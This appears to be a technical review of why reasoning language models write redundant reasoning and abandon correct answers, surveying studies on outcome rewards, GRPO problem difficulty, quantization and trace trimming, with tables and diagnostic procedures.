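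If outcome rewards leave models free to continue after they have solved a problem, their successful traces should contain a lot of unnecessary reasoning. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured this in four models. They sampled three traces for each of 60 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 150 problems from MATH-500, which gave 2,520 traces, and kept the 1,880 that ended correctly. They split each trace into steps and forced an answer after successive steps until the model got it right. If this first happened at step $k^*$ of $N$, the redundancy was

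$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

If a model is forced to answer after step 5 of a 20-step trace and answers correctly, the trace would therefore be 75 percent redundant. The researchers repeated the measurement by having GPT-4o mini, which isn't trained to write long reasoning traces, read the same partial traces and give the answer. The table shows average redundancy in percent.

| Model | GSM8K: own answers | GSM8K: outside reader | MATH-500: own answers | MATH-500: outside reader |
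|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 58.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 91.0 | 60.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 67.5 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.6 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 31.0 |

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, at least half the correct traces needed only their first step. In one example, R1 wrote 86 steps about the domain of a logarithm, although the outside reader could give the answer after the first. The later steps contained other derivations of the same result and doubts about what "log" meant.

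These percentages probably exaggerate how much reasoning comes after the model has found the answer. A first step often does little more than restate the problem, and if the model can answer correctly at that point, it may have been able to answer with no reasoning at all. The study always included at least one step, so it can't show how often the model could have done this. The outside reader's much lower figures for Qwen3 suggest that many of Qwen3's early steps didn't contain enough for another model to reach the answer. A check on how the researchers split the traces also gives about 76 percent for R1 on MATH-500 rather than 69, but the paper describes the two results as nearly identical and doesn't explain the difference.

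R1's redundancy fell from 71.5 percent on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 58.9 percent on the hardest, and the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 73.1 to 46.1 percent.

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* counts only answers that the trace states. Its measure, the Ratio of the First Correct Step, is

$$\text{RFCS} = \frac{\text{step where the correct answer first appears}}{\text{total number of steps}}$$

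More than half the correct MATH-500 traces scored below 1 for each of the three models tested (a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B). In one trace, the correct answer appeared after 500 tokens and the model wrote 452 more. But the threshold is strict, because the measure treats each line as a step and a single line after the answer brings the score below 1.

Both studies found that models write a lot after they could have stopped, but neither shows that the outcome reward is responsible. Zhai and colleagues argue that it must be, because it was the only thing their four models' training recipes shared. But the models had other things in common, including pretraining on text that contains worked solutions and self-correction. A better test would train two models from the same starting point on the same problems and make the reward depend on length for only one of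 them.

Both studies also measured redundancy only in traces that ended correctly, so their figures can't include a single abandoned answer.

### Does an outcome reward favour endless reasoning?

Zhai and colleagues also offer a proof that outcome rewards cause overthinking. In their model of reasoning, solving a problem takes $K$ successful advances. At each step, the reasoner does one of three things:

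- It tries to advance, which succeeds with probability $p$.
- It idles, for example by repeating or verifying something, which changes nothing.
- It stops, and gets a reward of 1 if it has made at least $K$ successful advances, or 0 if it hasn't.

Their theorem states that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal under this reward. To prove it, they take any such strategy and change it so that, whenever it would have stopped too early, it keeps trying to advance until it has $K$ successes. The new strategy always succeeds. They then argue that the original strategy must sometimes fail, because if it makes $M$ attempts, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^M$.

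The theorem is false as stated. Consider a reasoner that tries to advance until it has $K$ successes and then stops. It always gets the reward, and it needs an average of

$$\frac{K}{p}$$

steps, which is finite. If the problem needs one success and each attempt has a 50 percent chance, the reasoner takes two steps on average and is never wrong.

The claim about $M$ attempts wrongly assumes that the decision to stop doesn't depend on whether the attempts succeeded. If the reasoner in this example stopped after three attempts, they must have been two failures and a success. The proof's formula gives a probability of one eighth that all three failed, but the true probability is zero, because the reasoner would have kept going. The setup lets the reasoner base its choices on what has happened so far, and the improved strategy in the proof relies on this. That strategy adds at most $K/p$ steps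 on average to the original, so it is also finite.

The argument does hold for a reasoner that can't detect whether its attempts have succeeded. In the same example, two attempts give it a 75 percent chance of having solved the problem, five give it 97 percent, and ten give it 99.9 percent. Another attempt always improves its chances, and the reward doesn't penalize the extra steps. An outcome reward therefore encourages endless reasoning only if the model can't detect that it has finished. Otherwise, the reward is the same whether the model stops at once or continues for another thousand steps.

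Poor self-checking is therefore an important part of the explanation. Real models are between the two cases, since they seem to have some information about whether they are right but don't always use it. Adding a length penalty to the reward would discourage idling in both cases, but the reasoner that can't see its progress would also lose some accuracy.

Zhai and colleagues extend their conclusion to distilled models, arguing that a student inherits its teacher's behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover distillation, because fine-tuning has no reward to maximise. A student that copied finite traces perfectly would also write finite traces.

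The theorem's setup also gives the reasoner no way to undo progress, so once it has made $K$ successful advances, it can't abandon a correct answer. The theorem is therefore about redundant reasoning, and even a corrected version wouldn't explain why models find right answers but finish with wrong ones.

Suppose instead that every extra step had a 1 percent chance of permanently ruining a finished solution. A reasoner that could detect when it had finished would do best to stop immediately, because another 100 steps would reduce its chance of success to 37 percent. For a reasoner that couldn't, the best amount of rechecking would depend on the chance of repairing a wrong answer compared with the chance of ruining a right one. How much rechecking it learned would therefore depend on how often its answers were right during training, which depends on how hard the training problems were.

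## Training on hard problems and use on easy ones

A model trained mostly on problems it usually gets wrong can learn to second-guess its first answers. Second-guessing raises its score in training but may lower it on the easier questions people ask. The argument rests on simple arithmetic and some evidence that traces on easy problems grow longer during such training. But no published experiment seems to have measured whether harder training problems make a model abandon more correct answers.

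### The same habit on two sets of problems

Suppose a model always rechecks its answer three times, whatever the problem, and each recheck repairs 10 percent of wrong answers and overturns 2 percent of right ones. Rechecking then breaks even at 83 percent accuracy.

| Problems | Right before rechecking | Right after three rechecks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training problems | 30.0% | 47.0% | +17.0 |
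| Everyday questions | 95.0% | 91.3% | −3.7 |

Out of 100 everyday questions, the model repairs 1.3 of its 5 wrong answers and loses 5.0 of its 95 right ones.

An outcome reward would discourage rechecking if the training problems were like the everyday questions. One recheck adds 6.4 points on the hard problems and subtracts 1.4 on the easy ones. With a mixture of the two, a model that couldn't tell them apart would learn to recheck less only if more than 82 percent of its training problems were easy.

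The argument assumes that the model rechecks equally often on easy and hard problems and checks equally well on both. But models may recheck more often on easy problems. Kang and colleagues found that the eight models they tested stated more candidate answers per trace on easier benchmarks than on harder ones.

The second assumption looks doubtful. In the same data, DeepSeek-R1-0528 gained much more from rechecking on MATH-500, the easiest benchmark, than on AIME, the opposite of what the simple argument implies. Perhaps errors on easy problems are mostly slips, which are easier to repair, so the break-even is higher there too. High accuracy alone doesn't show that rechecking does harm.

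### Groups in which every answer is right

GRPO provides little training signal on problems the model nearly always solves. At 98 percent accuracy, about 72 percent of 16-trace groups contain only correct traces, and every advantage in those groups is zero.

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 42 to 50 when the developers added this step, called *dynamic sampling*, to their other changes. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling didn't improve accuracy with groups of 8.

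Dynamic sampling doesn't seem to worsen the mismatch between training and use, although *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. The groups that dynamic sampling discards would have had zero advantages anyway, and a group in which every trace ended correctly has no trace to punish for abandoning a correct answer. Suppose half the problems in a batch of 512 have a 30 percent success rate and half have 98 percent. Ordinary GRPO would get a signal from about 255 hard groups and 71 easy ones. Dynamic sampling would refill the batch to about 401 hard groups and 111 easy ones, which is the same ratio.

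The easy groups that do give a signal penalize errors heavily. If 15 traces are right and one abandons the correct answer, that trace gets an advantage of −3.9. In a group with 5 right and 11 wrong, each wrong trace gets only −0.7. With groups of 16, this extra weight means that training discourages the habit when about 75 percent of the problems are easy, rather than 82 percent.

Filtering the problems before training is a bigger concern, because it can remove this penalty altogether. Developers commonly sample each problem several times with the starting model and drop the ones it solves too often, but the rules vary a lot:

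- *Falcon-H1R* (2026) drops problems with a 100 percent success rate.
- *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) keeps problems that the model solves between 1 and 15 times out of 16. A problem with 98 percent accuracy has a 28 percent chance of surviving this.
- *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents for data analysis, samples 8 times and keeps pass rates from 0.1 to 0.8. The same problem would survive about 1 percent of the time.
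- *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) keeps only instruction-following tasks with a pass rate of 0.4 or less.

If developers filter the problems only once, before training, the model never attempts the removed ones during training. If it then learns to recheck too much and starts getting removed problems wrong that it used to solve, GRPO has no traces of those mistakes to penalise. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reduces this risk by repeating the filter after every pass through the data and returning some of the removed problems to the pool.

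Developers also need to measure difficulty with the model they are training and the token limit they will use. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised the limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems classed as hard fell from 33.1 to 10.6 percent. Some problems may therefore look hard only because the limit cut the model off, possibly while it was rechecking a correct answer.

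### Experiments that vary the difficulty of training problems

The closest evidence for the mismatch comes from *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the length of a model's answers to problems it already solved in every sample when GRPO began. These answers grew longer during training, on both training and held-out problems. On test problems, the model also used words such as "wait" and "however" more often, both on problems it always solved and on those it solved less than 60 percent of the time, though the increase was larger on the hard ones.

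Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learned these words on hard problems, where they help, and then used them everywhere. This is plausible, since the easy problems initially produced no advantages that could have taught the model to write more. But the comparison doesn't include a run without hard problems. Fine-tuning the same starting model on example traces also lengthened its answers to the easy problems, so reinforcement learning on hard problems can't be the only cause.

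In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty of the problems used to train the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. They first trained it on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its reasoning traces grew longer under PPO, which in their setup gave each wrong answer a negative reward. Under GRPO, every advantage was zero, and the traces shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers attribute the shrinkage to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which was the only part of the objective still active.

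They then trained the model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5, 25 and 16 percent of the time. With all three sets and both algorithms, traces became shorter as accuracy rose. This is evidence against the idea that a low success rate is enough to increase rechecking. However, the distilled model already rechecked a lot, and training repeatedly on four problems is very different from an ordinary training run.

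Several other experiments measured accuracy on easy problems instead of length. The most detailed of these, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), divided the training problems into easy, medium and hard sets by how often Qwen2.5-Math models solved them in eight attempts. The hard set produced the smallest gains, and training on the easy and medium sets together worked better than training on all three. The researchers also trained models on single problems. Training on a hard one sometimes made a model much worse at easier MATH-500 problems, in some cases worse than before training.

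Rechecking doesn't appear to explain that damage. When the researchers looked at harmful hard problems, they found cases where the model had earned its reward by stating the right answer without any reasoning. Training then reinforced that shortcut.

Training on hard examples can hurt performance even in models that don't reason. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on a dataset in which some classes were much more common than others. When they then applied GRPO mainly to the rare classes, the classifier got steadily worse at the common ones. They report similar forgetting in language models after prolonged training on hard problems. Since an image classifier doesn't recheck its answers, a reasoning model's drop in accuracy on easy problems isn't enough to show that rechecking is the cause.

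The design of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) would suit the question better. It trained copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for 400 steps each, one on problems the model solved 8 to 16 times out of 16 and another on problems it solved 1 to 8 times. Monitorability, meaning how well a reader can follow from the trace what determines the answer, improved much less after training on the hard problems. Counting the right answers each copy loses on the same easy test set would address the mismatch directly.

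### Putting easy problems back into training

The obvious fix is to train on a mixture of problems closer to what users will ask. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 in *Shorter but not Worse*. They kept moderately easy problems and gave them extra weight, but removed any that the model solved in all 16 attempts. They trained the model for 1,050 steps on this mixture, then for another 255 on progressively harder problems. Both stages had a 16,384-token limit and no explicit length penalty.

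Fatemi and colleagues propose a similar second phase for models that have already trained on hard problems. They trained with PPO on just eight problems from the hardest level of the MATH training set, chosen so that the model could solve them at least occasionally. The table shows results from both studies.

| Model and method | Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
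|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, more easy problems | GSM-Plus | 1,792 | 1,893 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, more easy problems | MATH-500 | 5,466 | 3,162 | 97.6 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, more easy problems | AIME 2025 | 21,090 | 9,368 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, eight problems | MATH-500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, eight problems | AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5 | 30.0 |
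| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, eight problems | MATH-500 | 3,718 | 2,041 | 92.9 | 90.3 |

Traces became much shorter in most cases, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 2.4 to 3.2 points. If the main effect had been to stop models abandoning right answers, accuracy should have risen. The models may have abandoned fewer right answers but also lost some reasoning they needed. Neither study counted abandoned answers, so we can't separate the two effects.

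GSM-Plus, a set of reworded grade-school problems, is the easiest benchmark in the table. If the mismatch argument is right, needless rechecking should be most common there, yet the traces became about 6 percent longer.

The token limit probably explains much of the shortening that Bounhar and colleagues found. At the start of training, more than 15 percent of traces hit the limit, and GRPO penalises such traces heavily on problems the model usually solves. The researchers don't report a run with the same limit and only hard problems, which would show what the easy problems contributed.

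Training only on easy problems also has a drawback. In *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained on easy counting problems did well on similar ones but failed on harder ones, while models trained on a mixture performed consistently across difficulty levels.

Problems that the model solves about 90 percent of the time are a reasonable choice for a training mixture. At that accuracy, about 81 percent of groups of 16 answers contain at least one wrong answer, compared with 28 percent at 98 percent accuracy, and the penalty for each wrong answer is still large. It also makes sense to keep some problems from the 98 percent range, since they are the most like everyday use, and to measure success rates again during training.

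### A separate token limit for each problem

Another approach is to allow long reasoning on hard problems and restrict it on easy ones. Zhai and colleagues recommend a token budget that depends on difficulty. Developers often don't know in advance how much reasoning a problem needs, but they can estimate it from a group of sampled traces. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this idea by optimising length only when every trace in the group is right.

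Wu and colleagues do it without adding length to the reward. Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, works as follows:

1. Sample 32 traces for a problem. If any is wrong, train on the group as usual.
2. If all are right, set a cutoff at the mean length plus three standard deviations.
3. Cut off any trace that exceeds this by at least 32 tokens, and score it again.
4. Apply GRPO. If one trace lost its final answer in the cut, it now scores 0 and gets an advantage of −5.6.

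This penalizes very long reasoning on easy problems, using some groups that would otherwise have taught the model nothing. It affected fewer than 0.5 percent of traces.

With the full recipe, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0 to 52.2 percent, while its average trace fell from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. Without the cutoff, the same recipe reached 51.5 percent with an average of 6,879 tokens, so the cutoff accounts for little of the accuracy gain and only about a sixth of the shortening. The training limit of 8,000 tokens probably accounts for much of the remaining shortening.

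Applying the cutoff to groups with wrong answers as well lowered accuracy to 47.8 percent, which supports exempting hard problems. Tighter cutoffs of one or two standard deviations made training collapse. The cutoff can only take effect in groups of more than ten traces, because in smaller groups no trace can be more than three standard deviations above the mean.

The method can reduce abandonment only indirectly, by weakening the general habit of rechecking. A trace that abandons a right answer ends wrong, so its group never qualifies for the cutoff. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the model abandoned fewer right answers in the shorter traces.

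## How to tell which cause is at work in a given model

Most of the four causes should act at a particular stage of training, so comparing a model's checkpoints is a good first test. Copied phrases should appear once the model trains on example traces, and the effects of the reward and of hard problems should appear during reinforcement learning. Other tests can then separate causes that act at the same stage. But training may not be the cause, because compressing a finished model can make it abandon far more correct answers.

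### Testing the uncompressed model first

Before deploying a model, developers often *quantize* it, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits to save memory. For *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, researchers at Meta quantized the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model with three methods (GPTQ, FlatQuant and AWQ) and had GPT-5 sort its wrong answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500.

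| Version | Wrong answers | Abandoned a correct answer | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 265 | 139 | 52% |

The uncompressed model abandoned a correct answer on 3.8 percent of the problems, close to the 3.4 percent that Zhou and colleagues measured for the same model by forcing answers. Compressing it with AWQ raised the figure to 27.8 percent, with no change to the reward or the training data. GPTQ doubled the number of abandoned answers, but it nearly doubled the other errors too, so it seems to have made the model worse in general. The researchers tuned GPTQ on reasoning traces and AWQ on general text, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

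In some of these cases, the model fails to finish rather than changing a correct answer to a wrong one. In the paper's example, the AWQ model works out that the largest eight-digit binary number is 255, then keeps questioning what "eight-digit" means and never gives a final answer.

To find out what compression had changed, the researchers gave both versions the same partial traces and measured how far their next-token probabilities differed, using the KL divergence

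$$D = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the uncompressed and compressed models give to token $v$. The two versions differed most where the uncompressed model was already uncertain, and the tokens with the largest differences included "wait", "but" and "alternatively". When several tokens are about equally likely, a small rounding error can be enough to start a recheck. This explains the extra rechecks better than it explains why they fail.

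The first step is to run the same problems on the uncompressed model. If abandonment drops to a few percent, the developer needs higher numerical precision rather than more training. Milder compression is less likely to be the cause. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that traces stayed about the same length with 4-bit weights and grew only under more aggressive settings, especially in small models.

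### Comparing checkpoints from each stage

The next step is to measure abandonment in the base model, then after fine-tuning, and again after reinforcement learning, with the same problems and sampling settings each time. The most useful figure is the share of traces that lose the right answer, out of those that reach it. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer in 55 of 100 traces and loses it in 4, and after reinforcement learning it reaches the right answer in 90 and loses it in 5. Abandonment has risen from 4 to 5 percent of all traces, but the model is better at keeping right answers, losing 5.6 percent of them instead of 7.3.

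If the base model already changes many right answers to wrong ones, the likely causes are its pretraining data and weak checking. A jump in these changes after fine-tuning would point to the example traces, and a jump after reinforcement learning would point to the reward or the training problems.

Few developers release all the checkpoints this requires, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for the open models described in *Olmo 3* (2025). According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of more selective data in a stage called *mid-training*. The Think version was then fine-tuned, trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally trained with reinforcement learning. A separate version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement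 learning.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often these checkpoints wrote "wait" on MATH-500 problems.

| Olmo 3 checkpoint (7 billion parameters) | Accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7 | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2 | 4.94 |
| RL-Zero | 84.9 | 12.68 |
| Think, before reinforcement learning | 90.0 | 3.86 |
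| Think, after reinforcement learning | 91.0 | 4.52 |

The Think rows used different sampling settings from the other rows, so they can be compared only with each other. These settings strongly affect how often a model writes "wait". At a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, RL-Zero wrote it 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens.

Olmo 3 began using "wait" during mid-training, when the data began to include reasoning traces. So it probably learned the word by imitation, but before fine-tuning, and removing "wait" from the fine-tuning traces might not remove the habit. Evidence from other models is consistent with imitation. In 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that didn't use "wait", the word stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, even though accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18. Developers fine-tuned 14 such base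 models on reasoning traces, and 13 began using the word.

These figures measure how often a model writes "wait", not how often it abandons an answer, and a model can recheck its work without using that word. Wei and colleagues found that checking words became more common when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. But when Kou and colleagues ran GRPO on the same base model, "wait" stayed at about 0.03 uses per 1,000 tokens. The training recipes may have differed in important ways, but the simplest explanation is that the two teams counted different words.

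The outcome reward alone can't explain RL-Zero's rise from about 5 to 12.68. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, and its use of "wait" fell to 0.81 times the starting rate. At the same step, the released RL-Zero run was at 1.58 times its starting rate. Both runs rewarded only correct final answers, so the difference must come from something else in the recipe. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 traces full of "wait", which raised its rate to 7.52. GRPO then removed the word completely.

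So if abandonment rises sharply during reinforcement learning, it makes sense to check the other settings, such as the division by trace length, the token limit and the choice of problems, before replacing the reward.

### Splitting the results by difficulty

If training on hard problems is the cause, the model should recheck its work on easy problems more than it did before that training, and abandon right answers on them. RL-Zero's use of "wait" rose from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K's grade-school problems, but only from 5.03 to 7.37 on AIME 2024. In the Think model, reinforcement learning raised the rate by about 13 percent on both benchmarks.

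RL-Zero's extra rechecking was thus concentrated on easy problems, as the hard-problem explanation predicts. But those rechecks may only have confirmed right answers, so we can't tell from the counts which cause is at work.

A better test is to estimate the repair and overturn rates separately for each difficulty level. If the rates are similar at every level and rechecking lowers accuracy only on the easy problems, the mix of training problems is the likely cause. If the model overturns an unusually large share of its right answers at every level, weak checking is the more likely cause.

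Measuring how often a model abandons correct answers takes many traces. If a model gets 95 percent of easy problems right at first and then abandons 2 percent of those answers, a sample of 2,000 traces would contain about 38 abandoned correct answers. Chance alone could put the estimated rate anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.6 percent. The actual uncertainty is larger, because a few problems often account for many of the abandoned answers.

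### Separating frequent rechecks from unreliable ones

A model can lose right answers because it rechecks too many of them or because too many of its rechecks end in a wrong answer. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) similarly separates the decision to try again from the quality of the new attempt.

Suppose one model rechecks 80 percent of its right answers and overturns 1 percent of those, so it loses 0.8 of every 100 right answers. A second model rechecks only 20 percent but overturns 10 percent of those, so it loses 2 of every 100. The second model has the more serious problem, even though it writes "wait" far less often. Copied phrases or the reward would explain why the first model rechecks so often, and weak checking would explain why the second overturns so many of the answers it rechecks.

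Kou and colleagues have a simple test of how selectively a model rechecks:

1. Take the first few correct steps of a solution, and make a copy with one arithmetic error in it.
2. Let the checkpoint continue from both versions.
3. Record how often it writes "wait" within two sentences.

The Olmo 3 base model wrote "wait" after 47.1 percent of the versions with an error and 19.9 percent of those without. For RL-Zero, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. The researchers summarise such a pair of rates as

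$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the rate after an error, $F$ is the rate without one, and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that wrote "wait" regardless of errors would score 0. Training raised the score from 0.77 to 1.29, so RL-Zero became more selective even though it also wrote "wait" more often after correct steps. This is evidence against blind copying in Olmo 3, at least for arithmetic errors. Most of its rechecks would still be unnecessary, though. If 95 of 100 steps are right, these rates imply about 24 "waits" after right steps and 4 after wrong ones.

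Kou and colleagues insert "Wait," after a correct step that the model had not questioned, then check whether the model replaces the correct value with a wrong one. As a control, they insert "Next," in other copies. A rise in wrong revisions from one checkpoint to the next would suggest that training had made the rechecks less reliable.

Using a language model to count revisions is risky. On 60 sentences from the base model and RL-Zero, one such judge estimated that the revision rate fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent, but human labels showed that it rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent. Developers should therefore hand-check samples from every checkpoint they compare.

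Changes in accuracy also need to be split between first answers and rechecking. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* points out that in the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues, training on the most rechecking produced accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and rechecking for only 0.3.

### Suppressing the phrases

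Making "wait" and similar words less likely while the model runs can show whether they lead to wrong revisions or only longer traces. The quantization study did this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the scores of 50 such tokens at every step.

In the AWQ model, abandoned answers fell from 139 to 58, and accuracy rose from 47.0 to 61.2 percent. Other errors rose by 10, so the penalty may have turned some abandoned answers into different mistakes. In the uncompressed model, traces became about 13 percent shorter, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 85.6 to 85.8 percent, a difference of one problem. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and reported the one with the best accuracy.

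They also penalised 50 random tokens, which had almost no effect on length or accuracy. Anyone repeating the test should include this control.

If abandonment falls, the phrases were probably triggering rechecks that made the model drop right answers. We can't infer from this where the model got the phrases, since the penalty worked best on a model whose extra "waits" came from compression. If only the length falls, the phrases mostly led to redundant reasoning, and something else is causing the abandonment. If accuracy falls, as it did when Long and colleagues suppressed every recheck, rechecking was doing more good than harm, and training it away would be a mistake.

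### Checking for a conflict with an early guess

A model may also keep rechecking a right answer because that answer conflicts with a guess the model formed when it read the question. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, estimated this guess by making models answer each question 64 times without any reasoning, then measured how far those answers were from the model's final answer. Traces were 21 to 43 percent longer for the half of questions with the larger gap. The models needed about the same amount of reasoning to reach a first answer regardless of the gap, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the extra length.

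The researchers then tried two interventions on the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model stated an answer, which shortened the subsequent reasoning by 31 to 53 percent. Accuracy barely changed on letter-counting questions and rose from 36.7 to 46.7 percent on AIME 2025, a gain of only three problems. The researchers attribute such gains largely to preventing traces from repeating themselves endlessly.

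The other experiment changed the guess itself by fine-tuning the model on statements that gave the answers to letter-counting questions. The control models were fine-tuned on statements about different questions.

| Statements used in fine-tuning | Tokens: control | Tokens: altered guess | Accuracy: control | Accuracy: altered guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, for questions the model had guessed well | 355.5 | 454.9 | 89.5% | 83.4% |
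| Right answers, for questions it had guessed badly | 600.8 | 412.1 | 67.0% | 76.6% |

This is good evidence that a conflicting guess causes extra rechecking. Accuracy may have dropped after training on wrong answers partly because the model abandoned right answers it had found, but in some traces it may never have found the right answer.

To test for this cause, a developer could compare the wrong final answer in each abandoned trace with the model's guesses for that question. Frequent matches would suggest that the model is going back to its first impression. The test should use questions with free-form answers, because chance matches are common on multiple-choice questions.

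Shortening a model's traces may not remove this cause. On the letter-counting questions, traces with a large gap were originally 32 percent longer than the others. When Dang and colleagues tried four existing shortening methods, those traces were still 27 to 46 percent longer. Deleting the question reduced the difference to 15 percent.

### Symptoms, causes and repairs

The last column shows whether experiments or inference support the link between each symptom and its cause. Most of the experiments measured phrases or trace length, so applying their results to abandonment is still an inference.

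| Symptom | Likely cause | Suggested repair | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment is much lower in the uncompressed model | Compression | Use more bits | Experiment |
| Rechecking jumps after training on example traces | Copied phrases | Cut the traces after the first correct solution | Experiment for phrases, inference for abandonment |
| Rechecking jumps during reinforcement learning, at every level of difficulty | Outcome reward or other training settings | Check the settings, then tie credit to the first correct answer | Experiment for phrases, inference for abandonment |
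| Rechecking lowers accuracy only on easy problems, with similar repair and overturn rates at every level | Training problems too hard | Add easier problems | Inference |
| The model overturns many right answers at every level of difficulty | Weak checking | Train the model to check better | Inference |
| Suppressing phrases shortens traces but doesn't change accuracy | Redundant reasoning | Penalise length, but only to save tokens | Experiment |
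| Wrong final answers often match the model's guesses without reasoning | Conflict with an early guess | No proven training fix; try removing the question after the first answer | Experiment for length, inference for abandonment |

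## Cutting training examples after the first correct solution

If a model learned to recheck from its example traces, developers can cut each trace after the first correct solution and train the model on what is left. For models that already reason at length, this saves between a quarter and a little over half of the tokens and lowers accuracy by up to 3 points. It looks like a worse idea for models learning to reason for the first time, because they seem to learn something useful from the rechecks. No published study seems to have measured whether trimming stops a model from abandoning correct answers.

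### The procedure

1. Sample several traces for each problem, from the model under repair or from its teacher.
2. Have a second language model list the candidate answers in each trace, and compare them with the known answer to find the first correct one.
3. Cut the trace straight after it.
4. Add the marker that closes the reasoning section.
5. Let the model that wrote the trace continue from there, so that it writes a final reply.
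6. Drop the example if the reply gives a different answer from the one at the cut.

Kang and colleagues prepared traces in nearly the same way for an experiment described below, but they cut at a chosen candidate, such as the third, whether or not it was the first correct one. Step 6 removed fewer than 0.5 percent of their traces.

Steps 4 and 5 show the student how to finish properly. Without them, trimming can do more harm than removing the reasoning altogether. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports this result for models that operate websites. A student trained on its teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5 percent of tasks, and one trained with no reasoning completed 33.6 percent. Students did worse when every block of reasoning was cut off at a fixed length, completing 31.0 percent with a 500-character limit and 26.8 percent with a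 250-character limit, probably because they had learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

The model may also keep reasoning inside the final reply, which would bring back the rechecks that were cut. *OS-Pruner* (2026) prevents this by opening an answer box at the start of the reply, and *REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) starts the reply with the words "Final Answer".

### Finding the place to cut

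Deng and colleagues compared several places to cut traces from the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. At each cut, they ended the reasoning and made the model answer. This tests only the cuts, since they didn't train a model on most of these versions. A "reflective word" is one like "wait" or "but" at the start of a sentence. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks.

| Where they cut the trace | Tokens kept (%) | Average accuracy (%) | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
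|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 100 | 80.4 | 91.7 | 48.3 |
| First answer, found by a 32B model | 75.7 | 80.6 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| First correct answer, found by a 32B model with the answer key | 66.3 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 51.7 |
| First answer, found by a 7B model | 69.7 | 75.8 | 86.5 | 42.9 |
| After 80 percent of the reasoning | 76.2 | 74.5 | 88.3 | 37.1 |
| Fifth reflective word | 38.5 | 58.5 | 89.7 | 16.3 |
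| First reflective word | 15.7 | 38.7 | 69.4 | 2.1 |

Cutting at the first reflective word is far too early, because models also question their intermediate steps before they have an answer. Waiting for the fifth such word lowers the score by only 2 points on GSM8K but by 32 on AIME 2024, so the rule would need a different count for each level of difficulty. Cutting at an answer adjusts to difficulty automatically. When the answer key was used, this method removed 46 percent of the tokens on GSM8K and only 8 percent on AIME 2024.

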